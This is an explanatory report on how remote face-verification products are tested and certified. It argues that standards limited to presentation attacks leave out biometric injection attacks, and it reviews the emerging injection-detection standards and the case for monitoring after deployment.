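# When one-time AI certification leaves out an attack class: biometric injection attacks and monitoring after deployment

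## How a face check is attacked, tested and certified

A certificate for an AI system records that the system passed specific tests, within a defined scope, on a given date. Most buyers cannot test these systems themselves, so they rely on the certificate. Attackers can use methods outside that scope, and they continue attacking after that date. False assurance is a reader's belief, based on a certificate, that a system resists attacks that the assessment did not cover or no longer represents.

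Banks and public services now verify new customers' identities online, usually by comparing a selfie or short video with the photo on an identity document. The industry calls this remote identity verification. The leading international test standard, ISO/IEC 30107, covers fakes shown to the camera but excludes fake data fed into the system behind it. A product can therefore legitimately pass without being tested against the second kind of attack. Laws on medical devices, cybersecurity and AI all require some monitoring of products after sale, but they differ on what triggers a new assessment and who must carry it out.

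### One bank sign-up, from camera to decision

Suppose a woman opens a bank account from home, on her own phone. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is mainly for federal online services, but it describes sign-up steps that a private bank would recognise. The provider collects one or two pieces of identity evidence, such as a driving licence, and enough details to single out one person. It checks that the licence is authentic and that the details match authoritative records. In the next step, verification, it checks whether the applicant is the licence's real owner. If she is, the provider opens the account and sends a notice to an address it has validated.

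The face check is part of verification. The phone's camera records her face, and an app or web page sends the images to the analysing software, often on a distant server. One component performs presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, which checks whether a live person was in front of the camera. Another extracts features from the face and compares them with those from the licence photo. A score above a threshold counts as a match, and the bank then applies its rules to reach a decision. Under NIST's limits, the matching software may accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right one at most once in 100. NIST also requires that fewer than 7% of impostor attacks get past PAD and matching in tests.

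Now suppose that the person holding the phone is a fraudster with a stolen licence. A presentation attack enters in front of the lens. The fraudster holds up a printed photo of the licence's owner, plays a video on a second screen or wears a mask, and the camera, working normally, records a false scene. An injection attack enters behind the lens. Here the fraudster replaces the captured images with others, and the camera may have been pointing at a wall. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard on the subject, fixes the moment exactly: the replacement happens after capture and before the software extracts features. (Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a language model reads, is a different thing.)

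The word "deepfake" blurs this distinction because it describes the material but not how it enters the system. The same synthetic video is a presentation attack when it plays on a tablet held up to the phone and an injection attack when it replaces the camera's data. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) attributes injection's advantage for attackers to image quality. Current liveness detection easily spots a screen, whereas injection involves no screen and the images lose little or no quality. Kévin Carta has a doctorate in the subject and edits the draft standard. He also directs CLR Labs, a laboratory that sells tests for both kinds of attack, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

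Injection attack detection (IAD) can look for signs that the data did not come from a genuine camera, or for signs that the face in the data is a replay, an alteration or a synthetic image. PAD overlaps with the second approach. NIST explains that an attacker must get forged media past the liveness check as well as into the data stream, which makes the attack harder, but it does not consider this enough in every case. Matching gives no protection, because a good forgery of the licence's owner is meant to match. An encrypted connection between phone and server does not help if the swap takes place on the phone, before encryption. NIST therefore requires providers to use protected channels, look for evidence of a genuine sensor and analyse the submitted media for forgery.

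### A map from 2001

All of this was known when the PAD standards appeared. At IBM's research laboratory, Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001) examined the security holes in biometric systems in *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics*, and worried most about unattended remote uses such as e-commerce. Their map of attack points, reproduced in *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences* (Roberts, 2006), follows the data through the system. Point 1 is a fake biometric at the sensor, and point 2 is a replay on the link directly behind it. The other six are the feature extractor, the features it sends on, the matcher, the stored templates, the link from those templates to the matcher, and the final decision.

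The framework part of the PAD standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) uses a version with nine points. It separates tampering with the match score from overriding the decision, but the two maps are otherwise largely the same. Presentation attacks are still number 1 and injection attacks number 2. The standard covers only presentation attacks.

In a second IBM report, *Biometrics 101*, Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002) listed eleven points of attack and described threat 2 as a replay of old recordings or an "electronic impersonation" on the channel between sensor and system. They judged fake or previously acquired biometrics, whether presented physically or electronically, to be the greatest threat of all, and expected electronic impersonation to become feasible if it was not already. The US standards committee INCITS also put input attacks and attacks on processing and transmission under separate headings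 in its *Study Report on Biometrics in E-Authentication* (2007). The first edition of the ISO/IEC framework came out in 2016, when the class had already been in the literature for fifteen years.

Roberts partly explains why testing began with photos and masks. Physical fakes required little technical knowledge and cheap materials, while most other attacks required some access to the inside of the system. But Roberts also reports that in November 2002, testers at the German magazine *c't* succeeded with both kinds of attack, fooling face recognition with a played-back video and attacking the data streams of biometric devices. Up to 2006, most such activity was by researchers.

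Many face checks now use a camera that the operator doesn't own. At an airport gate or an office door, the operator controls the camera and the cable behind it, but in a remote sign-up, as NIST notes, the provider controls neither the place nor the device. A fraudster can therefore work on point 2 in private and without hurry. Carta links the spread of injection to European rules on money laundering and electronic identity, which pushed banks and governments towards remote checks. Generative AI then supplied convincing faces at little cost. He also quotes a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024 from iProov, a vendor of face verification. Without a base number, that figure is little help in judging how common the attacks are, and the vendor gains from alarm. The change in official rules is better evidence that the threat had become practical. NIST lists controls for injection and forged media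 among the additions to its guidelines between the third and fourth revisions.

### Who vouches for what

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. On NIST's *Conformity assessment* page, the term covers a supplier's own declaration as well as testing, certification and accreditation, so a buyer can't tell from the term alone who did the checking. For a face check, several parties share this work, and each vouches for something different.

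The standard-setter, here a joint committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, writes the method, and a test laboratory applies it to a product. The laboratory iBeta, in Colorado, tested a device made by Iris ID between 24 November and 30 December 2025. According to iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025), its staff made 150 attacks with each of five types of fake, 750 in all, with a limit of 24 hours per type. They used what the letter calls mid-level methods and modelled the fakes on people who willingly supplied high-quality images of their faces. The device classified none of the attacks as "live".

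The accreditor assesses the laboratory, not the product. iBeta's accreditor is NVLAP, NIST's accreditation programme. NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2021), which was valid for one year, lists the parts of ISO/IEC 30107 that iBeta may test to.

A certifier sets a pass mark and issues a certificate to products that reach it. Pass marks and tests differ, so a buyer told only that a product passed doesn't know how strict the test was. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric components. According to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a product could let through up to 15% of attacks at FIDO's first level and 7% at its second, while iBeta's own tests against the ISO standard allowed no successes at Level 1 and 1% at Level 2. However, FIDO's tests used fourteen types of fake where iBeta's used five or six, and they also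 measured ordinary matching accuracy.

Finally, the buyer has to decide whether the tested product suits the intended use. Gail Audette, who managed iBeta's biometrics work, thought in 2021 that many buyers needed help with this. She called the market "the wild west" in a trade press interview, Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*.

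Part of the confusion comes from mixing up test reports and certificates. A test report records what a laboratory did and what happened. A certificate is a third party's statement that a product meets specified requirements. The Iris ID letter is a public summary of a test report, so strictly it is neither. iBeta tells its customers that a PAD test does not make a product "ISO certified", because the ISO standards contain no limit that would amount to certification, and NIST forbids both laboratory and vendor to claim otherwise. Some vendors have claimed it anyway, and Audette recalled NIST's press office contacting one company to have its website corrected. There is similar confusion about where the levels come from. Biometric Update traces them to iBeta, which adapted a proposal by the researcher Stephanie Schuckers, but iBeta's brochure attributes them to the ISO standard.

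The full reports are private, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta biometrics lab busy with 5 PAD tests, 1 for accuracy*. A liveness detector can stop every fake if it is strict enough to reject many genuine users too, and the share of genuine users that the Iris ID device rejected appears only in the unpublished report. Biometric Update gives 15% as the ceiling for such rejections, so a reader of such a letter cannot tell whether the product rejects one genuine user in a hundred or one in seven.

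### How a true certificate misleads

Even if every party above has done its work properly and no vendor has exaggerated, a certificate or confirmation letter can give a buyer false assurance in four ways.

The attack class may have been outside the scope from the start, as injection is under ISO/IEC 30107. A buyer can then misjudge what the certificate covers even if nothing happens after the test, but reading the scope carefully on the day of purchase would prevent this.

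A type of attack that the test covers may become cheaper after certification. Laboratories test against an attacker of limited means. In 2022 iBeta capped materials at $30 for each type of fake at Level 1 and $300 at Level 2. If a mask costs $2,000 at the time of the test and $200 two years later, the test would not have covered it, but a Level 2 attacker could now afford it, even though the product and the letter have not changed. A fall in the time or skill an attack takes, which laboratories score in an attack rating, has the same effect.

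An attack class may appear that nobody had described when the committee wrote the test. Injection is not an example, given its date on the IBM map, and clear examples in face verification are hard to find. New attacks within the known class of presentation attacks are much more common. Audette pointed out that FIDO prescribed ten of the twelve fakes in its test at that time. She expected vendors to design products to beat those ten, and attackers to learn to use something else. iBeta keeps some freedom by choosing the fakes afresh for each product and not letting clients pick them, but no laboratory can include an attack it has not heard of.

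Finally, the product or its setting may change. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025), dated 25 July, covers version 2.4.2 of the liveness software on the same Iris ID device. The Level 2 test, which began four months later, used version 2.5.3. Neither letter shows how much the update changed. Both letters also tie the result to a demonstration application on a Windows 11 PC. A customer who runs the same software inside a phone app has a different camera and operating system, and a data path that the applicant controls. NIST partly addresses this problem by asking providers to have independent bodies test attack detection periodically, and to assess performance in conditions close to real use.

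These failures need different remedies. Clearer scope statements address an exclusion but not a falling price. Requiring a laboratory retest after every major update catches changes in the product but misses new attacks on unchanged software. Monitoring after deployment has to cover what reading the certificate can't reveal, and four questions can be used to assess how well a regime does this. The Iris ID letter, which comes with no monitoring regime, gives a baseline for each question.

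1. What triggers a new look? It could be an expiry date, a software update, a reported attack or a change in the known threats. The letter has an issue date and no expiry date, and it names no event that would reopen the test.

2. Who can see the attack? A successful injection looks to the bank like an ordinary new customer, perhaps until a loan goes unpaid. The vendor may hold the images, if they pass through its servers. The laboratory sees nothing after the last day of testing.

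3. Who must act? Seeing an attack and having a duty to report it, fix it or warn other buyers are separate matters. The letter places no such duty on anyone. NVLAP does return to audit iBeta, every two years by Audette's account, but its subject is the laboratory's procedures.

4. What happens to the certificate? An authority might suspend it, narrow it, withdraw it or attach a warning. If a new attack defeated the Iris ID device tomorrow, the letter would remain an accurate account of 750 attacks in late 2025, and a buyer could go on reading it as a description of the product on sale.

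## What the biometric standards include and leave out

Two parts of ISO/IEC 30107 matter most to someone buying a face check. Part 1 is a framework that defines the terms, and Part 3 specifies how laboratories test presentation attack detection (PAD) and report the results. Each has had two editions. The scope clause in the first edition of Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2016), covers attacks that happen at the sensor while a person presents a biometric characteristic and excludes all others. The first edition of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2017), has the same limit. Both also exclude any assessment of overall system security.

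ISO and IEC replaced the two documents with *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) and *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). The new versions use "capture device" where the old ones used "sensor", but they keep the limit and the exclusion. The forewords list only harmonised terms in Part 1 and, in Part 3, a new metric, material on test roles and some clarifications. The committee therefore left injection attacks out more than a year after France began requiring tests for them.

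In Part 1, the committee acknowledged that attacks can happen anywhere in a biometric system and that both insiders and outsiders can carry them out, but it confined the series to attack point 1. The series does not cover protecting the sensor from modification, replacement or removal, or securing the link between the capture equipment and the rest of the system. Injection attacks use those two openings. Carta sorts injection methods into those that use false or modified cameras and those that replace genuine images on their way to the next module.

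The introduction to Part 1 could still mislead a hurried reader where it says that PAD can reduce the risk of attack in remote authentication over open networks. That is true of attacks with photos and masks, but remote sign-up also gives an attacker the easiest access to the link that the series leaves out.

### Two error rates and no pass mark

Part 3 defines two main error rates for PAD. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one type of fake that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it treats as attacks. If the Iris ID device had accepted 3 of the 150 attacks made on it with one type of fake, its APCER for that type would have been 2%. If it had treated 15 of 100 genuine presentations as attacks, its BPCER would have been 15%.

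Laboratories calculate APCER separately for each type of fake because an average can hide a hole. ISO/IEC give the example of a test with ten types, each presented 100 times. System 1 detects every attack with nine of the types and none with the tenth, which makes 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of the attacks with every type. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who finds out about the tenth type can get in every time. Its worst APCER is 100%, against 15% for System 2. For a single figure covering attackers of a given ability, Part 3 uses the rate for the most successful type. (NIST's 7% limit applies to a related measure that includes face matching, the impostor attack presentation accept rate or IAPAR.)

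Part 3 sets no maximum for these rates, as iBeta reminds its customers. A product cannot conform to Part 3, because the conformance clause applies to evaluations, which a laboratory must plan, carry out and report in the required way. A laboratory could write a fully conforming report on a detector that accepted every mask. At best, "certified to ISO/IEC 30107-3" means that a laboratory tested the product by the standard's method and that the product met a limit set outside the standard, by an organization such as iBeta or the FIDO Alliance. The phrase doesn't imply that the laboratory tested injection attacks. A public summary may not show how hard the test was, since Part 3 lets laboratories remove details of how they made the fakes and where the product was weak.

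The word "level" also causes confusion. In Part 3, the "levels of evaluation" describe how much of the system is tested: the PAD component, the capture equipment or the full system. A "full system" evaluation adds face matching, but testers still present the attacks to the camera. These levels are unrelated to iBeta's Level 1 and Level 2, which vendors advertise. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's explanatory page, calls confusing the two the industry's most repeated mistake and reports finding it in tenders as well as sales material.

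Results also become outdated quickly. According to the introduction to Part 3, even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless. The two Iris ID tests, for example, covered different software versions.

### From the IBM map to an injection standard

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, created PVID, which Carta describes as the first certification scheme for remote identity verification. PVID requires penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the service using presentation attacks, injection attacks and forged identity documents. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) then wrote a technical specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099. ISO and IEC are now developing an international standard from it, ISO/IEC 25456.

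The table's dates for the two projects are from Carta. The date of the French rules is from *ANSSI BSI Joint Paper remote identity proofing for EUDI*, which ANSSI wrote with BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. The planned year for the international standard is from a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

| Date | Event |
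|---|---|
| 2001 | IBM researchers list replay behind the sensor as attack point 2 |
| 2016 and 2017 | ISO/IEC 30107-1 and 30107-3 appear, limited to attack point 1 |
| April 2021 | ANSSI issues the PVID rules, which require injection tests |
| September 2021 | CEN starts work on an injection specification |
| November 2024 | CEN publishes CEN/TS 18099 |
| January 2025 | ISO and IEC start work on ISO/IEC 25456 |
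| 2027 (planned) | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 25456 |

The first scheme came 20 years after the IBM map, and the European specification came 23 years after it. The international standard will come 26 years after the map if it appears on time. These figures overstate the neglect, because few services in 2001 checked faces through users' own devices. The French rules are a fairer starting point, because by then a government agency considered the threat serious enough to require tests. CEN published its specification three years and seven months after those rules, and the ISO and IEC standard is due about six years after them. The international standard for attack point 2 will come eleven years after the international framework for attack point 1, which is next to it on the diagram.

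The international standard is late mainly because work on it did not begin until 2025. CEN took 38 months from start to publication, while ISO and IEC plan to take two to three years, with the European text to build on. David Yambay, iBeta's assistant director, says in the sponsored article that European standards come out faster because ISO's require so much cooperation and debate, but these dates only partly support this.

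In June 2026 ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* was still a working draft, at stage 20.60 on a scale where a published standard is at 60.60, so its publication may be some time away. Yambay described many points as still under discussion. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* called CEN/TS 18099 the only formal specification in operation for showing resistance to injection. It also reported that experts were discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognise.

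The European specification, CEN/TS 18099, is provisional. CEN approved it in October 2024 for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years, in late 2026, whether to turn it into a full European Standard. Until CEN decides, its members may keep conflicting national standards in force. A product certified today may therefore still be on sale after CEN has rewritten the specification or an international standard has superseded it.

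### What the rules now ask for

European rules go furthest. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published the first version of TS 119 461 in July 2021. Version 2.1.1, *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), refers to CEN/TS 18099 for injection attack detection (IAD) and to separate standards for presentation attack detection (PAD) and face matching. According to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*, a provider needs a high-level certificate for IAD and an equivalent assessment for PAD to reach the "Extended" level of identity proofing.

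The ETSI document has legal weight because the European Union made it, with adaptations, the reference standard for identity checks before a provider issues a qualified certificate. These certificates support legally recognised electronic signatures, and the companies that issue them are called qualified trust service providers (QTSPs). *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports that these providers face a deadline at the end of 2026 for tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching.

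The French and German agencies find the ETSI requirements too abstract and want more technical detail in CEN/TS 18099, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion*. They argue that results are hard to compare when auditors can interpret the wording in different ways. Their criticism carries some weight because ANSSI, the French agency, has run an injection testing scheme for longer than anyone else. However, the scheme has been small, with five solutions certified by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

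In the United States, by contrast, NIST's guidelines name a test standard for presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023, to go with the 7% limit, but for injection attacks they name no test standard and set no maximum error rate. Providers must test their image-analysis software on whatever forged and genuine media are available. They must also record which kinds of forgery they tried and how many got through, and share that record with any service that relies on their checks and asks for it. A bank could learn a good deal from the record, but it has to know to ask, and it can't easily compare two providers that chose different forgeries.

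NIST also added "continuous evaluation metrics" in this revision, which it finished in July 2025 after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 comments. These metrics are collected while a service is running, so they could show changes that a single laboratory test would miss. NIST recommends them but does not require them. The previous major revision dates from 2017, so a gap in these guidelines could last for years.

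Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) includes a programme for face checks in remote identity verification, added in April 2024. Its PAD test is demanding, since a product may accept at most 7% of attacks with any one type of fake and must accept less than 4% overall. For injection, the vendor still only has to document its protections, and the laboratory checks that the documents meet the requirement without having to attempt an injection. FIDO noted that later drafts might add penetration testing.

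FIDO added deepfake videos to its tests in August 2023, but only as presentation attacks. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a product as tested against deepfakes even if no laboratory has tried to inject one.

Laboratories and vendors have responded mostly to the European rules. In June 2025 the vendor Unissey obtained an IAD certificate at the middle of three levels, and it was aiming for the highest in 2026 (Biometric Update, *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification*). iBeta began selling injection tests in June 2026. Yambay said the approaching European deadline "basically is forcing a lot of vendors to look towards it". By September the number of qualified laboratories was growing (Mayhew, 2026, *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*). In October, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*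 (Burt, 2026) still described the vendors with confirmed compliance as an exclusive group. Most face checks on sale in late 2026 therefore probably have no independent injection test result, although some vendors may have tested privately.

### The injection standard has gaps of its own

The introduction to CEN/TS 18099 limits the standard to attack point 2, and the scope clause excludes the other eight attack points. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only one of those eight. Neither standard tests for an attacker who changes a "no" to a "yes" at the end of the process, which doesn't require a convincing face.

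A laboratory working to CEN/TS 18099 may count a PAD component among the defences against injection, but it does not carry out presentation attacks. It also tests whether genuine users get through, so a product cannot pass by rejecting everybody. A buyer who wants evidence on both attack classes needs two sets of tests, even if one component defends against both.

The specification also excludes evaluation of how the vendor has implemented cryptography, including secure elements, the protected chips that hold secret keys. Suppose a phone signs each image so the server can tell it came from a genuine camera. A tester may find a way to inject an image despite the signature, but checking whether the vendor stores the keys safely or verifies the signature correctly is outside the scope. Other rules depend on these defences. NIST requires protected channels and recommends that providers authenticate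 the camera or the device. A product could therefore be certified against injection attacks even if nobody independent had examined how it implements cryptography.

The last listed exclusion, which covers fakes that the system rejects for poor image quality, is easier to defend. Rejecting a blurred face because it fails a sharpness check is little evidence that the product can detect injection, and counting it would make the product look better than it is.

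CEN/TS 18099 also leaves out forged identity documents, because it defines an injection attack as replacing one biometric sample with another. In the bank example, the attacker could inject video of a forged driving licence as well as a fake face, and the face component's CEN certificate would not cover whether the licence was real. ANSSI and BSI show the face and the identity document as separate targets in their diagram of a remote check. PVID tests document fraud as well, and FIDO has a separate certification for documents.

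### The case for a narrow test

The committee behind ISO/IEC 30107 had practical reasons for covering only attacks at the camera, and CEN left cryptography to others for similar reasons, so it would be unfair to treat every exclusion as an evasion.

A test has to be manageable, and ISO/IEC consider it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to assemble a representative set of fakes even for presentation attacks alone. For fingerprints, a tester could easily define tens of thousands of variants from existing materials. A proper statistical study would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results would still not apply to new materials. Adding attacks on phones, networks and databases would multiply this work. A laboratory that tests attacks at only one point of entry can at least state what it did, repeat the test and report the results in the same terms as its competitors.

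The defenders can also point to a division of labour. FIDO quotes ISO/IEC 19989-1, part of a series on the security evaluation of biometric systems, which leaves most other attack points to general methods of IT security evaluation. This makes sense because someone good at making masks is not necessarily good at finding faults in an operating system, and banks have to protect their apps and servers whether or not they use biometrics. One large test of everything might check each part only superficially and still produce a certificate that sounded complete.

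ISO/IEC's web page for Part 3 gives the scope, including the exclusions, for free, although the full 39-page document costs 181 Swiss francs. Buyers who misunderstand a certificate could have avoided the error by reading one sentence on that page.

These arguments justify a narrow test, but they don't justify relying on that test alone. A narrow scope makes agreement easier but doesn't guarantee comparable results. According to the introduction to Part 3, error rates are not necessarily comparable between similar tests or reproducible by different laboratories.

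The division of labour works only if someone also tests for injection attacks, and a PAD report doesn't show the buyer whether anyone has. General IT security methods already existed, but in 2024 CEN still found no national or international standard on biometric data injection. Some of the defences are also biometric, so a general security tester might not know how to judge them. FIDO Alliance gives the example of projecting colours onto the user's face in a random order, which an attacker's video would have to imitate immediately. Carta had already told a workshop in May 2022 that PAD systems are not designed to recognise injection and that it needs its own detection methods, according to Biometric Update's *Workshop showcases EU progress on remote identity proofing but fragmentation persists*.

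### How vendors and buyers read the labels

Many people will read only a headline, not the scope clauses that the argument from openness assumes they read. *Twyn earns iBeta Level 2 for facial liveness detection* (McConvey, 2026) is a typical headline. It is accurate, but only readers who already know the industry's terms will see that it refers only to attacks at the camera.

Specialists also confuse these standards. Namirial's *Why ETSI TS 119 461 certification matters for remote onboarding* lists the certified components of the company's identity service, but swaps the standards for two of them, crediting injection attack detection to ISO/IEC 30107-3 and presentation attack detection to CEN/TS 18099. Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* repeated the error in November 2025. The components may well have passed the right tests and only been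 mislabelled, so this is no evidence of a weak product. But Namirial is a qualified trust service provider, and its readers include people who buy such services. If a specialist company and a specialist news site can both make this mistake, a bank's purchasing department could easily do the same.

A few examples can't show how often buyers are misled. The mistaken tenders that VU Security describes come closest to evidence that buyers are misled, because buyers write tenders. But VU Security doesn't say how many there were, and it sells competing products.

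Newer announcements name more standards. Liang (2026), in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*, reports certification to ISO/IEC 30107-3, ISO/IEC 19989-3 and CEN/TS 18099 together. A buyer can see from that list that the tests covered attack points 1 and 2, but not which product the laboratory tested. In November 2026 Persona (2026), an identity company, announced that it had earned the highest level of CEN/TS 18099. The evaluation covered its software kit for Android phones. A customer signing up on an iPhone or through a web browser sends images along a different path, so a bank that offers all three needs evidence for each.

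## What a passed test can and cannot show

Even when a laboratory has tested the right product against the right attack class, a clean result leaves some doubt. Suppose the laboratory makes 300 attempts with one type of fake and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher success rate would make that chance even smaller. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives almost the same answer.

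The Iris ID letter reports 150 failed attacks for each of five types of fake, so the rule gives a limit of 2% per type. Pooling all 750 attacks lowers the limit to 0.4%, but that limit applies to the average across types and could hide a weakness to one of them.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, as its heading states in *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), the British Standards Institution's edition of an international standard on biometric testing. Attempts with one mask are hardly independent. If a detector rejects the mask because of a visible seam, it will probably reject it all 300 times, and the laboratory will have learned about only one mask. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) specifies 15 test subjects for presentation attack tests, which helps. But if success depended entirely on whose face the fake copied, 15 subjects would amount to 15 trials, and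 a test with no successful attacks would rule out only success rates above about 18%.

The uncertainty is larger when a certifier allows some attacks to succeed. FIDO's 7% limit for each type of fake applies to the rate the laboratory measures. If 10 out of 150 attacks succeeded, the measured rate would be within the limit at 6.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 11%. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit because results vary between tests. It is more careful with ordinary matching errors, requiring the top of an 80% confidence interval to fall below the relevant limit.

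Even a low success rate per attempt can add up over repeated attempts. FIDO allows a user of a remote face check up to five transactions, and laboratories should switch this limit off while testing. If an attacker had a 1% chance of passing each transaction, five independent attempts would give nearly a 5% chance of passing at least once. A fraudster with 1,000 stolen licences could expect to open about 49 accounts with five attempts on each.

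The false accept rate, often the most impressive number in a vendor's brochure, measures how often the software matches one person's face with another person's document when the impostor makes no effort to deceive it. FIDO warns that the rate provides no information about a dedicated attack, so anyone with a good forgery might still be able to fool a product with a rate of one in 10,000.

All these limits apply only to the kinds of attack that the laboratory tried. In October 2026 Burt reported that an injection detector from the biometrics company Idemia PS had blocked every attack in an evaluation by the laboratory BixeLab. A result like that is stronger evidence if the laboratory made many varied attempts, but no number of failed attempts with photographs would show whether a system can block injection attacks.

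### What happens when attackers change method

Criminals use whatever attacks work, whether or not a laboratory included them in its test sample. A product's overall exposure therefore depends on what attackers do as well as on its own weaknesses. It is the sum, across all attack classes, of each class's share of attempts multiplied by its success rate.

Suppose a product lets through 1% of presentation attacks and 60% of injection attacks. If injection makes up 5% of attack attempts and presentation the rest, the overall attack success rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%. If injection grows to half of all attempts, the rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%. The product is unchanged, and its PAD report is accurate in both cases.

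If attempts are split evenly between presentation and injection attacks, better PAD would hardly lower the overall success rate. Cutting the success rate of presentation attacks from 1% to 0.1% would lower the overall rate only from 30.5% to 30.05%. Cutting the success rate of injection attacks from 60% to 5% instead would lower the overall rate to 3%.

The bank might not notice the problem early, because it mostly sees the attacks it stops. In the first case, 950 of the 1,000 attempts are presentation attacks, and the product blocks about 940 of them. It also blocks 20 of the 50 injections. Injections therefore make up about 2% of the blocked attacks but about three-quarters of the successful ones. A manager who set priorities by the blocked attacks would spend the money on better mask detection.

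There are reasons to expect such a shift. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, describes PAD as fairly mature and effective. He thinks injection is probably somewhat harder at first but can be scaled up in a way presentation attacks can't. He also mentions online communities that share information on injection, one of them with 45,000 users, though that figure doesn't show how many members carry out attacks. His company tests biometric products, so he has an interest in the market for injection tests.

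If injection is easier to repeat, attackers may make more attempts as well as switch from presentation attacks to injection. Suppose the 950 presentation attacks continue and injections rise from 50 to 950. The overall success rate is again 30.5%, but successful attacks rise from about 40 to about 580.

### How the draft injection standard decides who passes

A separate injection test would measure the missing success rate, or at least show whether injection works. The April 2025 working draft of ISO/IEC 25456 describes in detail how such a test could work. It is a first draft full of editor's notes, so any of the numbers below may change. According to Biometric Update, the general approach of scoring attacks by difficulty will probably stay.

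An evaluation under the draft starts with a security target, a document that identifies the product, its users and the setting of use. It lists the assets to protect, the threats to consider and the security functions that should stop them, and it states how often the vendor expects the product to reject genuine users. Either the laboratory or the vendor can write it, and the list of threats corresponds to the vendor's risk analysis. Before testing begins, the laboratory has to confirm that the document covers all existing threats. No laboratory can know every threat, so in practice this must mean all the threats it knows about.

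The amount of work then depends on the level of evaluation.

| Level of evaluation | Minimum types of fake data | Minimum injection methods | Person-days | Attacks the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | 2 to 3, or a self-assessment by the vendor | Up to Basic |
| Substantial | 10 | 2 | 25 | Up to Moderate/Substantial |
| High | 15 | 3 | At least 30 | Up to High |

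At the Basic level, the vendor or an evaluation centre issues a statement that the product meets a minimum set of technical requirements, and nobody has to attack the product. If a buyer knows only that a product was "assessed for injection", that assessment could be the vendor's own statement.

At the upper two levels, the draft also requires testing at least ten attack types, where a type is one injection method combined with one kind of fake data. The minimum effort for High is only five days more than for Substantial, and the time has to cover writing the security target, preparing the fakes, testing and reporting.

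The laboratory first tries to inject any data behind the camera. If it can't make an injection method work in the time available, it doesn't have to create the fakes. This saves effort, but a product can then pass because it blocked the injection, without anyone having tested whether it would recognise a deepfake. If a later injection method succeeds, the old report will contain no evidence of whether the product can detect the fakes. The draft recommends, but does not require, that products have both kinds of defence.

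### Two successes are enough to fail

Under the draft, a laboratory has found a vulnerability when an attack gets through once and the laboratory can repeat the success at least once. The draft sets no statistical limit for attacks. The pass rule does require at least 300 legitimate transactions, which show whether the product rejects about as many genuine users as the security target predicted. The recommended ceiling for that rejection rate is 15%.

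This is a sensible way to find attacks that work reliably. A laboratory that makes ten attempts with an attack that succeeds 60% of the time would see at least two successes more than 99% of the time. If the attack succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least two successes falls to about 0.4%, but a criminal who can automate the attack may be happy with a 1% success rate. ISO/IEC argue in the draft that showing whether a type of fake reproducibly succeeds doesn't take a very large number of injections. That is true when the attack works reliably, but many more injections are needed to show that an attack doesn't work.

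When an attack succeeds, the laboratory scores its difficulty, and the product can fail only if that score is at or below the level of the evaluation. If an attack rated High succeeds against a product in a Substantial evaluation, the product still passes, and the weakness becomes a residual risk.

There is a case for this rule, because any product would probably fail against an attacker with unlimited time and money, and a test that every product failed would give buyers no useful information. A lender that offers small loans may reasonably accept a weakness that only a team of specialists could exploit, but it has to know about the weakness to make that choice. Under the draft, the laboratory's report summarises the vulnerabilities and is meant to be public, but the vendor may keep it private. A buyer who sees only "Pass, Substantial" can't tell a product that resisted every attack in the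 test from one that the laboratory broke into twice with a difficult attack.

### How a laboratory scores an attack

The draft adapts its scoring method from smartcard evaluations. It divides an attack into discovery, which means creating it and showing that it works, and exploitation, which means repeating it under real conditions. The laboratory gives points in both phases for seven factors:

- time, from less than an hour to more than 25 working days
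- expertise, from a layperson to several experts in unrelated fields
- knowledge of the product, from public information to closely guarded secrets
- equipment, from ordinary devices to several custom-made ones
- access to the product, including whether the number of tries is limited
- access to the victim's biometric data, which for a face is usually easy because photographs are online
- scrutiny, meaning whether a trained person watches the check

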